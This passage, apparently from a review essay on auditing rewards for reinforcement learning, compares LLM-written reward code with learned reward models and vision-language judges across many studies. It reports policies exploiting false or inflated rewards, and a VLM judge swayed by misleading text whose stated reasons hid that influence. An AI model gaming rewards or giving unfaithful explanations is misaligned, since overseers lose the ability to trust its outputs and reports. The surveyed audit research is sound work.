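In their own GitHub data, the share of accepted agent-written pull requests that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. However, in 40.1 percent of cases the only person to examine the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written code. Reward code is probably similar, in that the engineer who runs the search is usually the only one who looks at the result.

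A tidy program can still have serious flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples of code from developers and three language models. The AI-written code was simpler, more repetitive and on average almost seven lines shorter, but it had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The models produced fewer defective samples than people in Python but many more in Java. The models are now old, and the study relied on tools that look for known patterns of bad code. Such tools can find an unused constant in a reward program, but they can't find a penalty that shrinks when it should grow, because the same formula would be correct for some other purpose.

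### Can language models do the reading?

One reply is that language models can read all this code even if people can't. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the most expensive setting of Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 12 cents per review. At that price, reviewing all 400 programs from a Eureka search would cost about $48, and reviewing the 807,693 scripts in SWE-Universe would cost about $97,000, although the real figures would depend on the programs' length.

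Accuracy is the harder part of review, and it depends heavily on whether the reviewer knows what the code is supposed to do. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, early 2025) tested how accurately two models judged 492 pieces of AI-written code. Given a description of the problem, GPT-4o was right 68.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9 percent. Both did worse without the description.

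Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on whether models catch bugs in code. Each experiment used five short functions, each with one planted bug, and each model reviewed every function five times. The first set had textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, and Claude caught them every time.

The second set of bugs broke field-specific rules. At first, the description inside each function stated the rule, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman then replaced these with neutral descriptions. Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time, because the code contained hints, and it caught the fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line where the market's convention is to work with logarithms. The function calculated the straight line correctly, and nothing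 in the code hinted at the convention.

For the third set, Zietsman used four AI reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models. They found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, while Claude missed it and described the swapped figures as correct. All four missed a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every review. So a second model can fill some gaps in the first one's knowledge, but not gaps they share. These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, so the percentages don't measure how often reviewers miss bugs in general.

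The same distinction applies to reward code. A model could catch the reversed speed penalty from the program alone, because the name doesn't match the formula. But in the Text2Reward experiments, a four-legged robot had to lie down with its torso the right way up. A reward function that gives credit for a low torso in any position looks complete, and neither a model nor a person could tell that a condition was missing unless somebody had said which way up the robot should be.

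AI reviewers can accept wrong code even when they have a description of the problem it is meant to fix. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework, along with the original report of each problem. The models could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Over 810 reviews, every combination of model and effort setting accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong changes. Opus accepted 67 percent of them at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, and it rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each setting. If one change in six is wrong, review by Opus at high effort would reduce the share of wrong changes from about 17 percent before review to about 9 percent of those accepted.

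Models can also review changes superficially. At low effort, Opus produced no visible reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved the change in all 18, and six of those changes were wrong.

The reviewer may have been right to accept some of the 55 changes counted as wrong. In a further check, a language model concluded that for 32 of them, the original report didn't call for the behaviour that the strict test required, so the fault may lie with the test.

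## The case that learned reward models can be audited too

Some researchers argue that people can find out a good deal about what a learned reward model rewards, even though nobody can read its weights. On this view, opacity is a matter of degree, and a thoroughly tested reward model may be better understood than a program that nobody has checked. Even when reviewers can see every line of a program, they can miss what is wrong with it.

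An auditor can score any input with a learned reward model, even an absurd one, measure how strongly each part of the input affects the score, and look at the activity inside the network. Most recent work concerns reward models for chatbots. These take a question and an answer instead of a state and an action, and they are usually language models with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

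### Early work on grid worlds and video games

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural-network interpretability methods to rewards. They trained small networks to reproduce known rewards, then made saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output.

In one grid world, a goal block appears in one of two corners and the agent gets a point for covering it. The reward network took as input an image of the grid before each move and another after it. The true rule needs both images, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. But saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal was visible in that image and 0 otherwise.

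They tested this guess with handmade images. The network gave a reward of nearly 1 when there was no goal on the grid, although the agent had reached nothing. It gave nearly 0 when there was a goal in each corner and the agent covered one of them. They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network mostly used the on-screen score.

Michaud and colleagues found a wrong rule without any code to read, but knowing the rule did not tell them how a policy would behave. When they put goals in both corners, the network's outputs were badly wrong. Policies trained on those outputs still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored slightly higher than not reaching one. They also warned that their methods could give people "a false sense of security", because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to.

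Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, made use of the fact that very different numbers can reward the same behaviour. They relied on a result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, known as potential shaping. Given a reward $r$, it defines a new one:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it is zero where an episode ends. Over an episode, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Since a policy can't change where it starts, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

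Suppose an agent can go from state A to state B and then to a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. Shaping with a potential of 2 at A, 5 at B and 0 at the goal changes the reward for the first move to 0.9 × 5 − 2, or 2.5, and the reward for the move to the goal to 1 − 5, or −4. Someone who saw only those two rewards would probably conclude that the designer wanted the agent to stay away from the goal. But the return from A for going to the goal has fallen from 0.9 to −1.1, while the return for staying at A forever has fallen from 0 to −2, so going to the goal is still better by 0.9. A reward program that produced these rewards would be just as misleading to read.

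Jenner and Gleave run this process in reverse. Their method searches for the potential that makes a reward as simple as possible, for example by making most of its values close to zero, and then plots the result. On a ten-by-ten grid, it recovered a single rewarded square from several heavily disguised versions. It helped much less with rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations, which often stayed noisy. In one test, they concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the learned reward. They also note that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so training may produce different policies from two rewards that are equivalent in theory.

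### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A small grid has few enough states to plot them all, but a chatbot's reward model has to score any text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, covered one small part of that space completely. They had each of ten publicly available reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

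Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to variations of "love", while the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly scraps of computer code, but the second-lowest of all was "homosexuals".

The researchers then compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts about 1.8 million times. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings agreed with the human ranking at 0.29 on average and with each other at 0.55. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Those users are not a representative sample, but the gap is large enough to need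 an explanation. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear too often in the examples of harmful answers used for training.

This method checks every single-token answer, so it would have found any unexpected token that scored highest. But real answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token ones. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It found odd, ungrammatical strings with extreme scores, but it can't rule out more extreme ones.

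### Values that come from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" seems to predate the reward models' training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with 54 questions and two word lists from psychology, one for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and one for communion (such as "love" and "friends"). When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words.

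The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases, using identical comparisons and settings. With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another set, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and this still did not close the gap between a third base model, Qwen, and either of the other two. Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, though that team's method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

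An auditor could therefore read every human judgment used in training and miss this bias, because it isn't in the judgments. They would need to know which base model the developers started from and test for its biases. A language model that writes reward code may also introduce biases, but these must appear in the program as a term, a threshold or a weight, where a reader has a chance of noticing them.

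### Translating a reward model into a rubric

Single words say little about how a reward model judges whole answers. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to write that down in plain English. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method called ARGO, which searches for a rubric that makes an ordinary language model judge answers the way the reward model does. A rubric here is a written list of criteria, and the search looks for the rubric $R$ that minimises

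$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p,\, q_R)\big]$$

For a question with two answers, $p$ is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better. The language model that follows the rubric, known as the judge, gives its own probability, $q_R$. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many such pairs of answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and here it works out as

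$$\mathrm{KL}(p,\, q_R) = p \ln\frac{p}{q_R} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_R}$$

This is zero when the reward model and the judge agree exactly. If the reward model gives 90 percent and the judge gives 60 percent, it is about 0.23. If the judge gives 10 percent instead, it is about 1.76, so a rubric is penalized most when the judge confidently contradicts the reward model.

ARGO uses reinforcement learning for the search. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each to many pairs of answers. The writer model gets more reward the more closely the judge's choices match the reward model's. ARGO also reviews earlier attempts and updates the writer's instructions with what worked and what didn't.

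The researchers tried this on two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users ranked concrete output, such as code and lists, above accuracy, and described such output as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, and listed a possible penalty for too much caution. The rubric for the experts favoured direct answers and short refusals, and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

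In a separate test on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken. These are useful findings, and it would have been very hard to get them by inspecting weights or by reading a huge pile of raw comparisons. (It is still unclear whether editing such a rubric would reliably fix the behaviour of a policy.)

For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's judgments reached about 76 percent accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64 percent for rubrics fitted to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in what people chose. If so, a learned reward model can be easier to describe than the human judgments behind it.

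### What could be in the other 24 percent?

An accuracy of 76 percent means that the judge and the reward model picked different answers for about one pair in four. Random guessing would match the reward model half the time, so the rubric gets the judge only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably harmless. If the reward model gives an answer 51 percent and the judge gives it 49, they count as disagreeing even though their scores are nearly the same. The judge may also misapply a good rubric. And ARGO writes one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse if the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents.

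But some of it could be a preference that the rubric doesn't mention. Suppose a reward model strongly favours a phrase that appears in 1 percent of the pairs. A rubric that left this out would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, so the search could easily miss it. A policy trained on that reward model could still learn to use the phrase in every answer.

An auditor can narrow this down by reading the disagreements in which the reward model was most confident. They should be a little careful with the agreements too. A rubric might credit an answer for its detail when the reward model was responding to its length, and the two would agree as long as detailed answers were also long. The judge also has its own tendencies and would presumably agree with the reward model fairly often even without a rubric.

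The most accurate rubrics were also less explicit. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had fixed caps on the score, and somewhat later ones had percentages, such as 20 percent for accuracy and plausibility. The best ones dropped most of these caps and percentages and left the judge, another neural network, to combine the criteria. An auditor can see from these rubrics which criteria count, but not how much each one counts.

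### Reward models made of named features

A different approach is to build a reward model whose parts people can name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, placed one halfway through a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers and calculated the reward as

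$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight. This has the same form as a lot of reward code, a sum of terms with a weight on each. But the larger version has about 65,000 features, of which no more than 192 are active for any one answer.

The structure didn't make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while the next-best model in the comparison scored 72.5. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer lowered the score to 68.4.

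The researchers thought there were too many features for people to interpret, so they had GPT-4o describe each one from examples of text that activated it. The table shows four of the features.

| Label | Weight | Text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A worked calculation ending in "247" |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
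| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | An instruction to delete evidence of hacking |

Two of these labels look doubtful. Offering to answer more questions has nothing to do with ethics, so the positive weight may partly reward a stock closing line. The joke is hardly derogatory. Eureka's reversed speed penalty also had a misleading name, but a reader could tell that from the formula. To check these labels, an auditor would have to collect many more examples and would still have to judge what they have in common.

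Others who work with these features are cautious about them. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) interprets two features and calls one interpretation "suggestive rather than definitive", because the feature also responds to common function words. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that such features are learned separately from the reward, so they may not be the ones that matter for people's preferences.

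Another gap arises when a sparse autoencoder is fitted to an existing reward model, because its features reproduce the model's activity only approximately. They leave a small part of the variation in reward unexplained, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis. The design by Zhang and colleagues avoids this gap because the reward is exactly the sum of its features. But it is a new reward model, so building it doesn't tell an auditor what an existing model rewards.

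### Changing the text and watching the score

Auditors can also look for changes that shouldn't affect a reward model's judgment but do. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took questions with two answers each, one already known to be better, and altered the text in ten ways. Five of these change the question, such as by adding typing errors or a random web link, and five change the answers, such as by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

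For each pair, they measured how far the reward model's probability for the better answer fell. They divided the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls to get an effect size. For example, an average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5.

To check whether the result could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual falls and recalculated it many times. If an alteration makes no systematic difference, the recalculated results should often be as bad as the real one. If only 4 of 999 are, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

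In reported tests of 26 reward models, 21 were not reliable on chat questions across both groups of alterations. Adding a random link to the question caused a significant drop in 13 of the models, and translating the answers did so in 22. The models did much better on mathematics and code.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether their audit predicted how well policies would do. They picked five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. With each, they trained one policy under normal conditions and another with altered questions and answers, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The higher a reward model's risk score, the worse the second policy tended to do, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Most of the other methods lack this useful check. But leaving out reward models with middling scores can make a correlation look stronger, and they trained the policies on the same chat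 dataset they used for the audit. An auditor also has to decide which alterations to try and how large a drop is acceptable.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest which alterations to test, instead of starting from a fixed list. The language model is given two answers, told which one the reward model scored higher, and asked to explain the difference, such as a friendlier tone. Another model then adds that quality to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the losing answer's score should rise and the winning answer's score should fall. The researchers used the results to train the explainer to give more explanations that pass this test.

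Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainers' suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o. Yet the explanations pointed to the winning answer 82 to 92 percent of the time. An explanation can evidently identify the winner without identifying what raised its score. The rewriting may partly explain the low pass rate, since it is hard to make an answer friendlier without also making it longer.

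Using only 50 pairs, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including those for padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. Another was for assertive language, which they illustrate by changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

### Can an auditor ever show that no bias remains?

Advocates of reward code can reasonably reply that these methods find some biases but can't show that there are no others. Each method covers only a range that somebody chose, such as one-word answers or ten kinds of alteration, and misses any bias outside it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and others related to the order of answers. They also found that familiar problems with length,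 flattery and overconfidence had survived earlier efforts to remove them.

Reading code can sometimes prove that something has no effect, which these tests can't do. The cube program described earlier takes four inputs, none of which is colour, so the cube's colour can't change what the program returns for given values of those inputs. With a neural network that works from camera images, an auditor could try a hundred colours and still not know whether the next one would change the reward. A reader can also be certain that the cube program never gives its bonus for a hold recorded as shorter than two seconds.

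These guarantees cover only the function itself. If a camera and an image-segmentation model supply the cube's position, as in Text2Reward's tests on a real robot, colour could affect the reward by affecting their estimates. A reader can also know everything a program rewards and still miss its flaws. They could understand all of one of the GRACE programs that ignored the order of the two doors and find no line that was wrong in itself. They would find the flaw only by comparing the program with the task. To show that no flaws remain, they would need a complete and correct statement of the goal, and the lack of one makes rewards hard to design.

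People also read less well than they could in principle, as Kaufman and colleagues' experiment with assertions showed. We can't easily tell whether audits of learned reward models do better, because these studies mostly looked for unknown biases and so couldn't count the ones they missed. One exception is a small check in the 2026 study by Christian and colleagues, who trained a language model to favour ten words related to authority and then compared how well several measures recovered those words. Similar tests with planted biases would give auditors a much better idea of how far to trust each method.

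Code is also not an option for every task. A short program can reward a robot for lifting a cube, but nobody has written one that can tell whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. For such tasks, an incomplete audit of a learned model may be the best available. Where both kinds of reward are possible, code has the advantage because an auditor can both read it and test it with made-up inputs, the way Michaud and colleagues tested their network. One made-up run with the doors opened in the wrong order could have exposed the flaw in GRACE's program, even to someone who had never seen the code.

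## Vision-language scores and code that depends on them

An auditor of a vision-language score can read the task description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", but can't read how the model matches pictures to it. The type of model determines what else the auditor can inspect.

### Measuring how well a picture fits a sentence

The older method uses a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which consists of two networks. One turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for an image. Training on captioned pictures pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as a reward:

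$$R = \frac{g \cdot s}{\|g\| \, \|s\|}$$

Here $g$ is the embedding of the task description, $s$ is the embedding of the current image, and $\|g\|$ and $\|s\|$ are their lengths. The reward is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give a reward of 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of unnamed numbers, so an auditor can calculate the score but can't tell from it which part of the image mattered.

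Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described in one sentence. It learned five perfectly, including kneeling and the splits, but never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. A reader could not have predicted from the sentences which poses would fail.

The researchers also plotted the score against something they could measure, which is a useful way to audit it. For a pole that has to stay balanced, the score was highest when the pole was upright, as it should be. For a car that has to climb a hill, the score peaked in roughly the right place, but training failed because the score was too uneven elsewhere to learn from. Training succeeded once they drew the hill and car more realistically, even though the task was the same. An auditor should therefore test the score on the same kind of pictures that training will use.

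Researchers still use similarity scores, partly because they are fast to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026) calculates one in about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for a method that first writes a caption. It was 72 percent accurate at scoring later stages of a task above earlier ones. *MARVL* (2026) warns that irrelevant visual details easily skew such scores and that the scores capture spatial relations poorly.

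### Asking a model for a rating

Newer systems show frames to a model that can answer questions and ask it to rate the behaviour. This gives an auditor more to inspect: the exact prompt, the frames and the model's stated reason. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate 2,831 robot videos from 1 to 5, and none did well on every kind of task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model often reported that a simulated robot had finished a task when it hadn't, and a policy trained on those reports learned to collect the false rewards and never solved the task.

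An auditor can change the frames a vision-language model sees and check whether its answer changes as it should. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed three models up to 12 frames from a clip and asked whether the robot was moving towards its goal or away from it. Most clips that showed progress came from the start of an episode, and hardly any of the others did, so a model could often guess correctly without following the motion. The researchers therefore also showed the frames in reverse order, which should reverse the answer.

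| Model | Correct on clips that lose progress | Also correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 76% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 78% | 62% |

The stated reasons are less dependable. Zhao and Yang found that misleading text beside the frames could change a correct verdict in all three models. Such text misled Qwen twice in a row in 37 cases, and the model's stated reason cited the text in 26 of them. In the other 11, someone reading the reason would not have learned what had changed the verdict.

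*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes other tests that need no access to the network's weights. An auditor can pair a video with the wrong instruction, which should lower the score, or change the camera angle, which should barely affect it. They can also hide the important object and check whether the model's output shows uncertainty. The survey cautions against treating a score from a model with no special training as a calibrated measure of progress, so 0.8 need not mean that the task is 80 percent done.

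### What the camera shows

People also have trouble judging some tasks from video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduces the BIRD benchmark, compares human ratings with a score that each test suite calculates from the simulator's measurements. Two people rated how fully a robot had completed its task in 257 clips.

| Test suite | Example task | Clips | Correlation with score | 95% interval |
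|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Pressing a button | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Making a one-legged robot hop | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | Scratching a patient's itch | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | Walking | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

In Assistax, success depends partly on how hard the tool presses on the patient, which is difficult to see. The arm often looked in the right place, and the raters gave an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average score was 0.24. In HumanoidBench, the raters gave an average of 0.10, compared with an average score of 0.33, because they didn't regard some high-scoring movements as walking or crawling. The low correlation there may be due as much to problems with the score as to the limits of video.

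This is a small study. Both raters were authors of the paper and knew its purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 on the 24 clips they both rated.

The study also tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge. In BIRD, such a judge sees 20 frames spread evenly over a run. An Assistax run lasts 1,000 steps, so the judge sees about one step in 50 and could easily miss a brief contact. For policies with low scores, Claude's ratings were about as close to the score as human ratings. For policies with high scores, its average error rose to about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. This loss of accuracy on better policies is a problem for any search that relies on the judge to choose between reward programs.

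A more basic problem was that the camera angle hid the outcome in some clips, and the model scored them anyway. People noticed this when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered them again from a better angle. An auditor can do the same check in a few minutes by looking at the exact frames the model receives and asking whether a person could tell what happened. If the answer depends on speed or force, the model probably needs those measurements too.

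### A second model that looks for inflated rewards

A reward model can also score a video of something that hasn't happened. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a video generator to predict what a robot would do if it carried out a short series of actions, and a reward model scores the predicted video. An alternative that scores higher than an existing example can replace it in the data the robot's policy learns to copy. But the video may show a secure grasp when the real grasp would slip.

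The researchers collected 32,000 pairs of predicted videos and actual runs, mostly to train the reward model and a second model called an auditor. They label a reward as inflated if the reward model predicts at least 0.58, the actual run earns at most 0.42, and the gap is at least 0.20. The auditor learns to recognise inflated rewards from the reward model's predictions and uncertainty, and from basic measures of video quality.

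In 384 simulated test situations, choosing by predicted reward alone replaced 310 examples, and 219 of the replacements (70.6 percent) were worse than the originals. Requiring a clear lead over the original lowered the share that were worse to 121 of 186 (65.1 percent), and adding the auditor lowered it to 59 of 111 (53.2 percent). Given one inflated reward and one that was not inflated, the auditor would rate the inflated one as riskier about 77 percent of the time. Policies trained on the selected examples succeeded in 76.25 percent of trials, compared with 73.25 percent for policies trained on the originals. The auditor accounted for about half of that gain.

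The auditor helps, but more than half of the replacements it accepted were worse. It is another neural network, and it flags suspicious scores without explaining what the reward model's scores depend on. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is much easier to read, did nearly as well. When each method chose 111 replacements from the same candidates, 58 of the auditor's choices were improvements, compared with 52 of the regression's.

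The target that the reward model learns to predict is also partly readable. It comes from a formula with five quantities measured from the actual run:

$$(0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

$P$ is progress, $G$ is whether the robot is pursuing the right goal, $M$ is how well it handles the object, $E$ is steadiness and $S$ is safety. A run with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 0.35, which a separate rule lowers to 0.339. A reader can decide whether that penalty is harsh enough, but can't learn from the formula how the neural network estimates the result from a predicted video.

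### Readable code with an unreadable input

The same problem arises when a reward program calls a neural network directly. Here is a made-up example:

```python
def cup_reward(image):
    p = detector(image, "cup on shelf")
    return 1 if p > 0.8 else 0
```

A reader can understand every line of the program, which gives a reward of 1 when the detector's output is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise, but can't tell which images will get a reward of 1. The detector might respond to a cup in front of the shelf, or to a picture of a cup on the wall. The code would look much the same if it called a classifier trained on examples of success, or a vision-language model that answers a question.

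Schoepp and colleagues divide rewards from language and vision-language models into reward functions, which are code, and reward models, which output a score. This program combines the two, and calling it "reward code" makes it sound easier to audit than it is. In the cube program from the first section, the cube's height came from the simulator, so a reader knew what the number meant. A reader of this program would also have to audit the detector, using altered images and the other tests described above.

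Even a good detector can produce false rewards. If it wrongly detects a cup on the shelf in one frame out of 1,000, and its errors are independent, a 200-frame episode has an 18 percent chance of at least one false reward. Training can make false rewards much more common, because the policy learns to return to the situations that produced them.

Real systems use similar code. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a method that compares an image with a goal and several alternative goals, then converts the similarities into a probability for the goal:

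$$p = \frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{c_i/\tau}}$$

Here $c_0$ is the image's similarity to the goal, the sum covers the goal and all the alternatives, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect $p$. The reward is 1 if $p$ is above a threshold.

Reading this rule is still useful because it shows that the reward depends on the list of alternatives. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.8. If the image has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.28 to the only alternative, $p$ is about 0.88 and the policy gets its reward. Adding another alternative with a similarity of 0.29 lowers $p$ to about 0.67, and the same image gets no reward. A reader can calculate all of this from the formula, but can't tell from it why the image's similarity to the goal is 0.30.

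### Programs written from pictures

Writing the image processing as ordinary code too avoids an opaque detector. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images as input. Given a picture of the starting situation and one of the finished task, the model wrote programs to find the relevant objects and check for success. In a grid world, its program identified a key as a yellow shape with more than four corners and counted it as picked up when it disappeared from the image.

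A reader can check every step of such a program, including how it recognises a key, and could foresee that anything covering the key would count as picking it up. But rules about colour and shape fail easily. Shadows and overlapping objects caused errors, and the researchers kept object colours fixed to make the tasks easier.

Venuto and colleagues considered having people inspect the programs but thought the code was too complex for this to work at scale. Instead, they ran each program on 2 recordings of an expert and 100 of random behaviour. A program passed if it reported success in both expert recordings and in fewer than 10 percent of the random ones. One early program counted the agent as having the key whenever the agent was close enough to the key, which happened in 43 percent of the random recordings, so it failed. Another treated all the blue blocks as a single object, whose centre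 was too often inside the target area by chance.

As with GRACE, the test can miss errors that random behaviour rarely reveals. Venuto and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put several red blocks into bowls. If the program recognises only one block, it will report success as soon as that block is in a bowl. The expert eventually puts every block in a bowl, and a random robot seldom puts any there, so the faulty program would pass. They suggest also checking when the program reports success, which should be near the end of an expert recording. A program that missed some blocks could report it too early.

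## Does reading a reward tell people what behaviour it will produce?

To predict behaviour from a reward, a person has to work out which course of action earns the most in total. Experiments suggest that people often get this wrong, even when the reward consists of only four numbers.

Knowing what a reward is given for seems to be separate from knowing what behaviour it will produce. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), an MIT doctoral thesis, tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's. The measures fell into two groups, with those in each group rising and falling together. One group reflected whether people had the right features and weights in mind, and the other whether they had the right behaviour in mind.

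### Testing whether someone understands a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sets out four such measures in a plan for a series of experiments. It considers only linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a situation by a weight and add up the results.

Two of the measures concern the reward itself. People either describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, or pick features from a list and give each a weight. The researchers turn each answer into a set of features and rankings, such as "distance counts for more than fuel", and compare it with the correct set:

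$$\text{score} = \frac{|A_H \cap A_R|}{|A_H \cup A_R|}$$

$A_H$ is the person's set and $A_R$ is the robot's. If the robot's reward has three features with different weights, the correct set contains three features and three pairwise rankings. Someone who names two of the features and ranks them correctly has three of the six items and scores 0.5.

The other two measures concern behaviour. People choose the best of several routes, and their score is the share of correct choices. Or they show the route they think earns the most reward, and the researchers calculate

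$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

where $R(\xi^*)$ is the reward for the best possible route and $R(\xi^H)$ is the reward for the person's route. If the best route earns 10 points and theirs earns 7, they score 0.7.

Sanneman and Shah warned in this plan that people might understand every feature and weight and still be unable to work out the best course of action from them. They expected a list of weights to work best for simple rewards, and examples of behaviour to work better for complicated ones.

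*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported more favourable results for the list of weights, finding that showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. This favours reward code, which states the reward about as directly as possible. But when rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found them more work. Workload was also higher when people were given full or nearly full information. In complex cases, combining several features into one broader concept reduced the workload and supported understanding better than any other method except showing the reward directly.

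The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size or the number of participants, so an auditor can't use it to decide how many terms are too many. Still, it gives some experimental support to Field and colleagues' view that a reward with 7 variables is easier to understand than one with 66. Working reward code also contains thresholds, curves and conditions, which a linear reward doesn't have, so it may well be harder to follow than its number of features suggests.

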